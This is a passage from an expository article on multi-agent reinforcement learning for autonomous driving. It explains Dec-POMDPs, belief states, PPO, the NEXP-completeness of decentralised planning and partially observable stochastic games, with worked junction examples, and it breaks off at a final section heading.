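# Decentralised execution in multi-agent driving: Dec-POMDP models and the difficulties of training one shared policy

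## Background: learning to drive among other learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning for driving, several vehicles in the same traffic learn by trial and error how to steer, accelerate and brake. Each vehicle acts on what it can perceive from its own position. Whether it arrives, and how soon, also depends on the vehicles around it, which change their behaviour as they learn. Most of the field's concepts and methods come from the older problem of a single learner in surroundings that follow fixed rules.

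### One car

In reinforcement learning for driving, the agent is the car's control program. The environment is everything the program cannot change at will, including the road, the other traffic, and even the car's own engine and tyres. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, uses driving in an exercise on where to draw this boundary. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, or decisions about where to go. The theory does not determine which to use, so the designer sets the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards.

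At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state), takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number. For example, in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026), each simulated car chooses every second whether to raise or lower its target speed by 5 metres per second. The reward is +50 for crossing the junction, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other step.

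The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual measure is the discounted return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts; close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. With γ set to 1 for easy arithmetic, a car that waits and crosses on its eighth step has a return of 7 × (−5) + 50 = 15. A car that accelerates into a gap and crosses on its fifth step gets 30. If it collides on that fifth step instead, it gets −320.

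A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. It gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. To improve a policy one has to know which actions were good, and a raw return is a poor guide, since a return of 15 may be excellent in a dense jam and feeble on an empty road. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, therefore work with a difference. Let V(s) be the return to expect from state s under the present policy, and Q(s,a) the return to expect after taking action a there and following the policy from then on. The advantage is

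$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A positive advantage means the action earns more than the policy usually does in that state. Nobody knows V exactly, so a network called the critic learns to predict it. If the critic predicts 15 at the junction and the car earns 30 by accelerating, the estimated advantage of that action is +15. If the car crashes, the estimate is −335.

The critic also makes it possible to estimate the advantage after a single step, before the outcome is known. The estimate is the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. Suppose the critic predicted 15, and the car then accelerates, loses the 5 points for the step, and reaches a position where the critic predicts 27. The estimate is then −5 + 27 − 15 = +7. These estimates fluctuate less than full returns, but errors in the critic's predictions carry over into them.

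A policy gradient method turns advantages into learning. It adjusts the network's parameters θ along the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$ over a batch of recorded driving, where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The first factor is the direction in which the recorded action becomes more likely, so the product raises the probability of actions that did better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The danger is overshooting, because many adjustments from one batch can carry the policy far from the behaviour that produced the data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits this. It compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one, as a ratio r, and maximises the average of

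$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

typically with ε = 0.2. If accelerating had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, the objective gains nothing more from that recorded action once its probability reaches 0.6. (The clip removes the incentive to go further; it does not forbid it, and other data in the batch can still push the probability past 0.6.) The program then collects fresh driving with the new policy and starts again. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective without a limit averaged −0.39, mostly because of a disastrous result on one task.

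### What one car cannot see

The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four items (S, A, T, R): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected immediate reward R(s,a). The next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Whether this Markov property holds depends on what the state description includes. At a junction, positions alone would not be enough, because where a car will be in a second also depends on its speed.

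An agent in an MDP knows the state, but a driver knows only part of it. A parked van may hide a side street, and the driver cannot see whether an oncoming driver intends to give way. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two items to the MDP's four: a set of possible observations and the probability O(s′,a,o) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Different states can produce the same observation, so acting on the latest observation alone is risky, and the agent needs to remember earlier ones.

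For one agent there is an exact answer to what it should remember. It keeps a belief state b, a probability for every possible state of the world, and after each action a and observation o it updates the belief by

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability that the world has moved to each state, the factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has it, no further detail of its own past would help it predict or collect more reward. The POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, and one agent can in principle plan in it, though the computation is usually far too large to do exactly.

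At the junction, suppose a crossing car will either yield or go, with even odds at first. In each second, independently, a car about to yield has an 80 per cent chance of slowing visibly, and a car about to go has a 20 per cent chance. One sighting of slowing raises the belief that the car will yield to 80 per cent, two raise it to about 94, and three to about 98.5. If accelerating always causes a crash when the other car goes, the returns above give accelerating an expected return of 30 − 350p, where p is the probability that the other car goes, and waiting an expected return of 15. Accelerating is therefore better only when p is below about 4.3 per cent, which takes three sightings. Edging forward to see past the van would be evaluated in the same way, because a POMDP does not treat actions that gather information as a separate category.

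### A second learner

Every number in that example depends on the other driver's habits. If those habits don't change, the single-agent model still holds, even when the other driver reacts to the car in complicated ways, because a fixed way of reacting is part of the transition function T. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe single-agent methods as treating other road users as part of the environment, with behaviour that is fixed or comes from a separate model. They defend the approach on the grounds that it takes little compute to train and matches the position of a real automated car, which has no access to other drivers' intentions.

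The trouble starts when the other car learns too. The transition probabilities that one agent experiences are, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, an average over everything the other agents might do. For the first of two cars this comes to

$$T_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \pi_2(c\mid o_2)\,P(s'\mid s,a,c).$$

Here c runs through the second car's possible actions, $o_2$ is what the second car observes, and $\pi_2$ is its policy. (With more cars, the sum runs through every combination of their actions.) The physics of the junction, P, and the first car's road, sensors and rewards all stay the same, but $T_1$ changes as the second car's policy changes. Early in training the second car might go in 10 per cent of encounters, so that accelerating has an expected return of −5 and the first car should wait. Once the second car has learned to brake, it might go in only 2 per cent. Accelerating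 then has an expected return of 23 and is the better choice. When the first car learns to accelerate, the second car's best choice may change too.

Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents that learn independently violate the assumption of fixed transition probabilities, so the single-agent convergence guarantees no longer hold. The effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies (*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, 2026; MARL is short for multi-agent reinforcement learning), and on the road they usually know very little.

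Even after both cars have finished learning their policies, each has its own observations and would have to reason about what the other has seen, so a single belief over road positions no longer contains all the relevant information. The standard model for cooperating agents in this setting is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) presents it as the extension of the POMDP to several agents with separate observations and a shared reward.

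### Three settings on the road

Researchers train several road users together for different purposes. The most obvious is to coordinate a fleet of automated vehicles that share a junction or a motorway merge. Lifshits and colleagues put five cars at a junction, three of them learning and two driving straight through at a constant 20 metres per second. They recorded no collisions in 100 test episodes, though these used the same 72 junction configurations as the training. A version trained with three learning cars also succeeded in 94 per cent of trials with five. However, the cars depend on a central program that receives the position and velocity of every vehicle and broadcasts four numbers each second. Each car observes only its own motion and those four numbers, so without the broadcast it would have no information about its neighbours.

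In mixed traffic, where automated vehicles and human drivers share the road, engineers can use a few automated cars to try to smooth the flow for everyone. When a driver brakes a little late, the driver behind brakes harder, and a wave of stopping travels back along the queue. An automated car that leaves a longer gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. The engineers control only a small share of the vehicles, and much of the benefit goes to people in the other vehicles. A natural reward is some measure of the whole flow, such as average speed.

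Other projects train driver models for use only in simulation. An automated car under development needs simulated traffic to train in, and Rahmani and colleagues find that the popular simulators mostly provide simple rule-based cars or replayed recordings. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the car under test does, so it cannot yield or hesitate in response. A learned driver model can respond, and researchers copy it across many vehicles to populate the simulation. Self-play systems, in which a policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself, grew partly out of the need for responsive traffic. Success is defined differently here than for a fleet, because drivers that never misjudge a gap would make a good fleet but would represent human traffic poorly.

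All three kinds of work depend on a driving simulator, a program that takes every vehicle's action and returns the next traffic situation, each vehicle's observation of it, and the information needed to compute rewards. Policies are trained in simulators because reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of experience, and the trial and error by which a policy learns would wreck real cars. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, that simulators gain speed by giving up detail. CARLA renders streets, weather and sensor readings in three dimensions, while MetaDrive omits fine visual detail and gives each agent a list of numbers describing its surroundings, so it needs much less computing power.

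All of this work raises the questions of which decision problem the vehicles face and what goes wrong when one network learns to drive every vehicle. Lifshits and colleagues call their problem a Dec-POMDP, and their formal objective adds up the rewards of all the cars. That is reasonable for a fleet with one operator, but cars that belong to strangers have no obvious reason to maximise this sum. One network controls all the learning cars at that junction. This is attractive because, as Schmidt and colleagues note, there are fewer parameters to train and every car's experience contributes to the same policy. But each update then changes a car and its learning neighbours at once, and the training method has to cope with both changes.

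## The Dec-POMDP: definition and computational cost

A Dec-POMDP has the same parts as the POMDP of a single car, except that every agent has its own actions and its own observations. The reward remains a single number, common to all. In notation close to that of Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, the model is the tuple

$$\langle I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ R,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ h\rangle.$$

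A joint action a contains one action for each agent, and a joint observation o one observation for each. At a junction without traffic lights, the elements could be these:

| Element | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | the automated vehicles |
| S | the states | position, speed, lane and intended turn of every vehicle, and whatever else affects what happens next |
| $A_i$ | the actions of agent i | Stop or Go |
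| T(s,a,s′) | probability that joint action a leads from s to s′ | how vehicles move and how human drivers react |
| R(s,a) | one reward for the whole team | vehicles that got through, minus vehicles still queueing |
| $\Omega_i$ | the possible observations of agent i | its own position and speed, and what it knows of the others |
| O(s′,a,o) | probability of joint observation o | blocked views, sensor errors, lost messages |
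| h | the horizon, a number of steps | the length of the episode |

(Some versions have a discount factor γ in place of the horizon, and some have both.)

Much of the right-hand column comes from *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which models a four-way junction where automated vehicles mix with human drivers. The state is a list of records, one per vehicle, with entries such as position, speed, time spent waiting and intended direction. Each automated vehicle has an exact record of itself. For every other vehicle, it uses the latest valid record received by radio. If a message is late or lost, it keeps the old record, so two cars can hold different records of a third. Only the first vehicle in each lane chooses between Stop and Go, and the ones behind follow it.

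The state S of a Dec-POMDP must contain everything that affects the next step. The recorded state for this junction omits whether each simulated human driver is hesitant, nominal or aggressive, which matters for as long as the driver is there. It also omits messages in transit, which determine what a car will observe a moment later. These omissions do little harm in practice, since the simulator tracks both, but theorems about Dec-POMDPs apply only to the model whose state includes driving style and messages in transit.

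Human drivers are part of the model without being agents, because nobody is choosing a policy for them. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) puts their random behaviour into the transition function, along with the flow of traffic and the effects of the automated cars' actions. All the automated cars there receive one team reward, which favours efficient traffic and discourages excessive control actions. Fan and colleagues are less strict. Each of their vehicles has seven reward terms of its own, for things like progress, delay and collisions, plus a shared term for the junction. The stated objective then averages the vehicles' own terms and adds the shared one, which makes a single number again. (If each car maximised its own reward instead, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game, which the next section takes up.)

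### Policies and the narrow gap

By step t, agent i has a history of local observations $\bar o_i^{\,t} = (o_i^1,\dots,o_i^t)$, which is empty at the start. Its policy $\pi_i$ assigns an action to every history it might have. The joint policy π is the collection of all these policies, and its value is the expected total reward,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t = \big(\pi_1(\bar o_1^{\,t}),\dots,\pi_n(\bar o_n^{\,t})\big).$$

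An optimal joint policy is one with the highest value. Only execution has to be decentralised. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, assume that the agents can share all their information while they plan, but not once they start to act.

For planning, it is enough to look at policies without randomness. A randomised joint policy is a lottery over deterministic ones, so its value is an average of theirs, and at least one of them does as well as the average. (This assumes that each agent may have a different policy, which one shared network may not allow.)

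Consider the smallest traffic problem with something to coordinate. Two cars meet at a gap between parked vans that is wide enough for one, and each chooses Go or Yield. The team reward is:

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −10 | 1 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 1 | 0 |

A central controller obtains the maximum reward of 1 by sending one car through and holding the other back. Two separate policies can do equally well if the planner decides beforehand that car 1 always goes and car 2 always yields. Acting separately does not reduce the reward here because there is nothing to observe.

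Decentralised execution starts to reduce the reward when each car knows something the other does not. Suppose that each car is ready to move only half of the time, independently of the other, because it may have stopped to let a passenger out. Only the car itself can tell whether it is ready, and a car that is not ready stays put whatever it chooses. A central controller that can see the state of both cars sends one that is ready and obtains 1 unless neither is, for an average of 0.75. Without the controller, car 1 can go whenever it is ready while car 2 always yields, for an average of 0.5. If car 2 also goes whenever it is ready, exactly one car moves half of the time and both move a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. The best joint policy without the controller therefore makes car 2 yield even when it is ready and car 1 is not, which happens a quarter of the time.

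How much an agent should use its private information depends heavily on the penalty for choosing a different action from its partner. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives the example of two rescuers who must each enter one of two doors. Each has a private signal about where the victim is, which is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. If the penalty is −2, the rescuers do best by following their own signals, for an average of 5.36. If it is −20, following the same signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an average of 0. On the road, a mismatch can be a collision, while using private information cleverly often saves only a few seconds. A trained policy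 that follows a rigid priority rule and disregards some of what it observes may therefore be behaving correctly.

### Why the cars have no common belief

When there is only one agent, a belief can replace its history because that history contains everything known about the hidden state. At the gap, each car knows whether it is ready itself and gives even odds that the other is. The cars therefore have different beliefs, and neither can compute the other's.

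The difficulty grows over several steps. To predict what happens next, car 1 has to predict what car 2 will do, and this depends on car 2's history, which car 1 has not seen. So car 1 needs probabilities for car 2's possible histories as well as for the state of the road. Car 2 has the same problem, so its behaviour may depend on its estimate of what car 1 has seen, and so on. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary of an agent's own history is sufficient.

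If car 2's policy is fixed and known, the regress stops, and car 1 faces a single-agent problem in which car 2's history is part of the hidden state. But the planner is searching for both policies at once, so it cannot take either as given.

A planner working before the drive can still use something like a belief. Once it has fixed the rules by which the agents act up to step t, it can compute the probability of every combination of a state and one history per agent. This distribution is called the occupancy state. For the two rescuers, just after they receive their signals, it has eight entries, one for each combination of a door and a pair of signals. The current occupancy state and the rules for the next step determine the next occupancy state, so a Dec-POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are these distributions. However, this MDP is very large, because its states are distributions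 over all the agents' histories and each action is a set of rules stating what every agent would do after every history it might have.

### Counting policies

Without randomness, a policy for h steps is a tree. The first node holds the first action, one branch leaves it for each possible observation, and every later node holds the action to take after that sequence of observations. With two possible observations and three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes, an example that *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) also gives. Any action can stand at any node, so the number of policies per agent is

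$$|A|^{\frac{|\Omega|^h-1}{|\Omega|-1}},$$

where |A| and |Ω| are the numbers of actions and observations. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon. For two cars with two actions and two observations each:

| Horizon | Nodes in the tree | Policies per car | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

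At one decision per second, an encounter of ten seconds has a number of joint policies that is 616 digits long.

Other sources, such as *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), include the agent's own past actions in its history, which raises the number of policies per agent at horizon 3 from 128 to about two million. The extra policies differ only in what the agent would do after actions it never takes, so they add no new behaviour.

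Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint policies by its own number of policies. Karabulut and Braun show that this growth can be limited if agents are interchangeable, because then it matters only how many agents follow each policy, not which ones. Twelve agents with eight policies each have about 69 billion joint policies, but there are only 50,388 ways to divide the agents among the policies. For a fixed horizon and a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows polynomially with the number of agents. However, cars in the same traffic are rarely interchangeable, because two interchangeable agents must be able to swap actions in any state without affecting what happens. If a car brakes while the one behind it accelerates, the result is very different from when the front car accelerates and the rear one brakes.

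### The complexity theorem

A problem with many policies is not necessarily hard. A central controller that received both cars' observations would have four possible joint observations and four joint actions. At horizon 3 it would have about 4.4 trillion policies, compared with 16,384 for the separate cars, but its problem belongs to an easier complexity class.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here is the full tables of transitions, observations and rewards. The problems must be yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether some joint policy achieves an expected reward of at least K. For an MDP, this question is P-complete, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time. For a finite-horizon POMDP, it is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, but all known exact methods can take exponential time.

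In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a conference paper from 2000 that went online later, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that the question is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Here the proposed solution is the joint policy, which takes exponential time just to write down. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and that every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so none of them is harder.

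No polynomial-time algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs, because P and NEXP are provably different. The same conclusion for POMDPs would require a proof that P and PSPACE differ. If NEXP is larger than exponential time, as complexity theorists believe, then even exponential time is not enough in the worst case, and Bernstein and colleagues expect exact algorithms to need doubly exponential time. The completeness result assumes a horizon smaller than the number of states. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable under several ways of adding up reward, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

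The same paper covers a special case, the Dec-MDP, in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state. The gap with the passengers is an example, since the two cars between them know everything. The paper proved that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete for three or more agents by adding a third agent to an arbitrary two-agent Dec-POMDP. The third agent observes the whole state but has no influence on anything, so the combined observations now determine the state and the problem is as hard as before. This argument does not work for two agents. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved the two-agent case with a longer argument in the later journal version, also titled *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Dividing the knowledge among the agents is therefore enough to make the problem this hard, even when no fact is hidden from all of them.

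### Where the jump comes from

A planner for one agent can treat each history separately, because the history fixes the belief and the best way to continue does not depend on what the agent would have done after some other history. A program can therefore search the tree one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory, so it needs only polynomial memory.

With two agents, the branches depend on each other. The right action for car 1 after one history depends on what car 2 does after each history it may have had in the meantime. Each of car 2's actions must in turn suit every history of car 1 that is consistent with car 2's own history, and those histories of car 1 involve further histories of car 2. The program therefore cannot solve one branch and discard it, but has to choose two complete tables jointly, and these have exponentially many entries.

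The proof in the conference paper makes this exact with a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether a square board can be filled with tiles of given types without breaking rules about which types may lie next to each other. This problem is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous board. The number 1,024 has eleven binary digits, but a board 1,024 cells wide has over a million cells.

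Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a Dec-POMDP with two agents. A random process draws two cells and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own cell. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one correct tiling, for instance if the cells are the same but the tiles differ, or if the cells are neighbours but the tiles do not fit. Otherwise it scores zero. Neither agent knows which cell the other has, so each answer has to be right for every cell the other might have. The team can be sure of never losing a point only if both agents follow the same correct tiling of the whole board, and such a policy exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

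A single controller that saw both cells would only need to choose two tiles that fit that pair, and it could choose different tiles next time, so it would never have to solve the puzzle.

### Easier classes

Goldman and Zilberstein asked which restrictions make decentralised problems easier. The most important is independence, where the state splits into one part per agent and each agent affects and observes only its own part. If the agents' observations together also determine the state, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, because each agent needs only its current local state and the time, not its history. A policy therefore shrinks from an exponentially large tree to a table of manageable size. There are still exponentially many possible tables, and the common reward still links the agents.

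The problem becomes P-complete if it also has a single common goal, the same cost for every action and no exchange of information. Each agent can then plan its own lowest-cost path to its part of the goal and ignore the others. This still works with several possible goals, provided that no agent gains by switching goals on the way. With a common goal but without the independence, the problem remains NEXP-complete.

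Delivery vans working in separate districts and rewarded for the total number of customers they serve would come close to the independent case. Independence fails when drivers have to coordinate, as at a junction, where whether one car can move depends on where another has stopped.

Some problems also have structure that makes them easier in practice without putting them in an easier complexity class. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes an exact approach, based on the occupancy state, that can handle several standard test problems because it groups similar histories and keeps only a window of recent observations. Its running time is still exponential, and the solution can be suboptimal when something important happened before the window began.

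### What communication changes

Letting cars communicate does not necessarily make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding messages with a cost leaves the worst-case complexity of every class they study unchanged. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the general problem with communication is NEXP-complete, but becomes PSPACE-complete, like a POMDP, when communication is free.

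The results are consistent once the problem includes a penalty for sending messages. A model with such penalties includes the case where the penalty is so high that no agent should ever send a message. That case is the original Dec-POMDP, so the general model is at least as hard to solve. Even with a moderate penalty, the planner must also determine when a message is worth sending, and each agent must decide this from its private history.

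At the gap, suppose car 1 can send a message that reduces the team's reward by c. A good plan is for car 1 to send it only when it is not ready. If car 2 receives the message, it goes if it can; otherwise it waits. Car 1 sends the message half of the time, so the team's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 − c/2, which is an improvement if c is below 0.5. If c is zero, the cars do as well as the central controller.

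When messages are free, immediate and reliable, it is optimal for the agents to send each other everything they observe, because an agent with more information can still act as it would have with less. All agents then have the same history and compute the same belief, so each can work out the best joint action and carry out its own part. This makes the team equivalent to a single agent whose observations and actions are the joint ones. If the pooled observations also determine the state, the problem is fully observable, which makes it P-complete.

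Even in this favourable case, the single agent's list of actions grows exponentially with the number of cars. With five actions each, ten cars have 9,765,625 joint actions, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in this number may still be far too slow. The sharing must also be complete and immediate, which it is not in real traffic. Fan and colleagues assume that messages may arrive late or not at all, and that human drivers send none. Because choices made on different information may conflict, their cars also exchange their intended choices of Stop or Go, and each car then runs a local check that can change its own Go to Stop.

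### What this means for learned driving

NEXP-completeness describes the hardest problems that fit the definition, such as those that encode a tiling puzzle. It does not show that any particular junction is hard, and the narrow gap example is easy enough to solve mentally. Nor does it predict how often a trained policy will crash.

Training programs also attempt a different task from the one the theorem covers, which is to find the best joint policy, or decide whether one of a given quality exists, from complete tables of the model. PPO attempts neither, and it stops with no guarantee of how close its policy is to the optimum. Giving up that guarantee makes the computation feasible. Accepting a policy guaranteed to be near the optimum would not be enough, since Goldman and Zilberstein cite a result by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the optimal solution is also NEXP-hard in the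 worst case.

Garrido-Merchán warns that the most common error in this area is confusing results about planning with results about learning. The two are still connected, and his rule of thumb is that the hardness of planning limits what any amount of data can achieve. A learning method that quickly found the optimal joint policy in every simulator would also be a fast planning method, because one could build a simulator from the model's tables and run the method in it. So there is little hope of a general training algorithm that always finds the best decentralised driving policy with a reasonable amount of computation, and more simulated miles will not change this. Success has to come from exploiting the structure of traffic, improving communication, or accepting good policies that are not optimal.

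Settling for good policies rather than optimal ones makes the results harder to judge. In simulation, Fan and colleagues' system reached a completion rate of 97.53 per cent and a collision rate of 0.10 per cent. These figures are respectable for such a difficult class of problem, but computing the optimum for a junction of this size is infeasible. Researchers can compare such a system with other methods and with an idealised controller that has all the information, but they cannot tell how much of the remaining shortfall is due to the training and how much would be unavoidable for any set of cars acting separately.

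## Whether traffic is a team problem

Modelling traffic as a Dec-POMDP means accepting four premises:

1. All the agents share one reward.
2. The set of agents is fixed.
3. The transition function can absorb every other road user.
4. Someone chooses all the policies together, before the drive.

The definition and the complexity results assume all four premises. Each is true of only some traffic, and one can fail while the others hold.

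### One reward for all

A company that runs every automated taxi in a district can treat them as a team and hold one taxi back for ten seconds so that five others save four seconds each. Strangers have no reason to accept such a trade. Suppose a driver cuts in near the front of the queue at a motorway exit, which saves that driver 30 seconds but delays each of the 20 drivers behind by 2 seconds. The group's total travel time rises by 10 seconds. A policy trained to minimise that total would therefore join the back of the queue, but one trained to minimise only its own car's travel time would cut in.

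Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object to cooperative training on these grounds, since real vehicles mostly have separate operators and self-centred objectives. (Some designers compromise by adding a share of the neighbours' rewards to a car's own, a method that belongs with credit assignment.)

### Vehicles that enter and leave

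The set of agents is fixed for a platoon of lorries travelling together from depot to depot, or for cars on a closed test track. On an open road, the set changes constantly because vehicles join and leave at ramps.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, fix the Dec-POMDP model by letting its set of agents change over time. At step t the agents are the connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) in the zone, $\mathcal{N}_t$, and a random traffic flow determines $\mathcal{N}_{t+1}$. Each vehicle has nine actions, combining three lane-steering choices with three speed choices, so there are $9^{|\mathcal{N}_t|}$ joint actions. Five vehicles have 59,049 joint actions, and six have 531,441.

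A changing set of vehicles can still be modelled as an ordinary Dec-POMDP if there is an upper limit to how many can appear in an episode. The modeller lists them all as agents from the start, gives each one a dummy action and an "absent" observation while it is off the road, and records in the state which vehicles are present. The hardness results therefore still apply. Fan and colleagues do something similar at their junction, where the set of cars is fixed for the episode but not every car makes a decision at every step.

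The answer also depends on whether a vehicle's return includes what happens after it leaves. Under a team reward, if a car brakes hard just before its exit, the wave of braking behind it still counts in its return. *COIN* (2026), a method for training several self-driving cars together, instead adds up each vehicle's own rewards from the step it enters to the step it exits, so anything that happens behind the car after its exit has no effect on its return.

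### Other road users as part of the environment

If other drivers react in a fixed way, their reactions can go into the transition function. This condition holds exactly in a simulator whose human drivers are copies of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. *CoopDistill* (2026) treats human drivers' responses as a random input to the dynamics. Han and colleagues average over the responses, as in the earlier formula for two cars, except that the behaviour $\pi_j$ of driver j also depends on a hidden intention. For the average to be a proper transition function, the intentions must be part of the state, as they are in Han and colleagues' model, and each $\pi_j$ must stay the same. Han and colleagues call these behaviours time-varying, which is harmless if the variation follows from something in the state, such as traffic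 density, but not if the drivers themselves are changing.

The way other cars are driven can change. If people learn over several weeks that automated cars always brake for them, they may start to pull out in front of those cars more often, and a rival company can replace its driving software overnight. No single fixed transition function describes traffic both before and after such a change.

### Policies chosen together

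A company that installs the software in all its cars can choose their policies together. At the narrow gap, it can adopt the rule that car 1 goes and car 2 yields. The opposite rule is equally good, and another company may have chosen it.

Suppose two companies each pick one of the two rules at random, and their cars meet at the gap. With the team reward used before, the cars earn 1 if the rules match, which happens half of the time. A quarter of the time both cars go and lose 10, and a quarter of the time both wait and earn 0. The average is (1 + 1 − 10 + 0)/4 = −2, which is worse than the 0 they would earn by never moving, even though both companies trained an optimal policy for the same reward. Sharing a reward is therefore not enough, and the companies also need to agree on a rule. Human drivers take no part in this planning, which causes difficulties covered later under mixed traffic.

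### Giving each agent its own reward

Replacing the one reward function of a Dec-POMDP by one function per agent gives a partially observable stochastic game (POSG),

$$\langle I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ \{R_i\},\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ h\rangle.$$

Agent i now has its own expected return,

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Dec-POMDPs are exactly the POSGs with identical rewards. If $R_1=\dots=R_n=R$, every $J_i$ equals the team value V, and the game is the Dec-POMDP with reward R. Conversely, any Dec-POMDP becomes a POSG if each agent receives a copy of R.

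When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, so the usual aim is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy π* from which no agent can gain by changing alone: $J_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ge J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)$ for every agent i and every policy $\pi_i$, where −i means all the other agents. In a team, an optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could improve its own return would improve the team's. But a Nash equilibrium may not be optimal. Suppose car 2 at the gap is an ambulance, and the team earns 5 instead of 1 when it goes first. It is still a Nash equilibrium for car 1 to go and the ambulance to wait, because if only car 1 changes, nobody moves and the team earns 0, and if only the ambulance changes, they crash.

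In *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Palanisamy (2019) argued that the POSG is the right model for connected vehicles, which exchange information by radio. Single-agent models break down once other vehicles learn too, and some problems have rewards that are neither completely aligned nor completely opposed. The POSG allows for both. Palanisamy's simulation platform supports cooperative, competitive, independent and mixed tasks. In one scene, learned policies control two cars, a motorcyclist and a pedestrian at a junction.

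The argument is sound as far as realism goes, but a more general model is harder to solve and to specify. Palanisamy concedes that POSGs have no computationally tractable solution outside special cases, such as two players with opposite interests, and hopes that communication will help. A general method for POSGs would also have to solve every Dec-POMDP, so solving POSGs in general cannot be easier. If the human drivers become agents too, each needs a reward, and nobody knows what those rewards are. Two of the original problems also remain, because vehicles still enter and leave, and cars whose designers chose different equilibria can still crash at the gap.

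### What published work calls a Dec-POMDP

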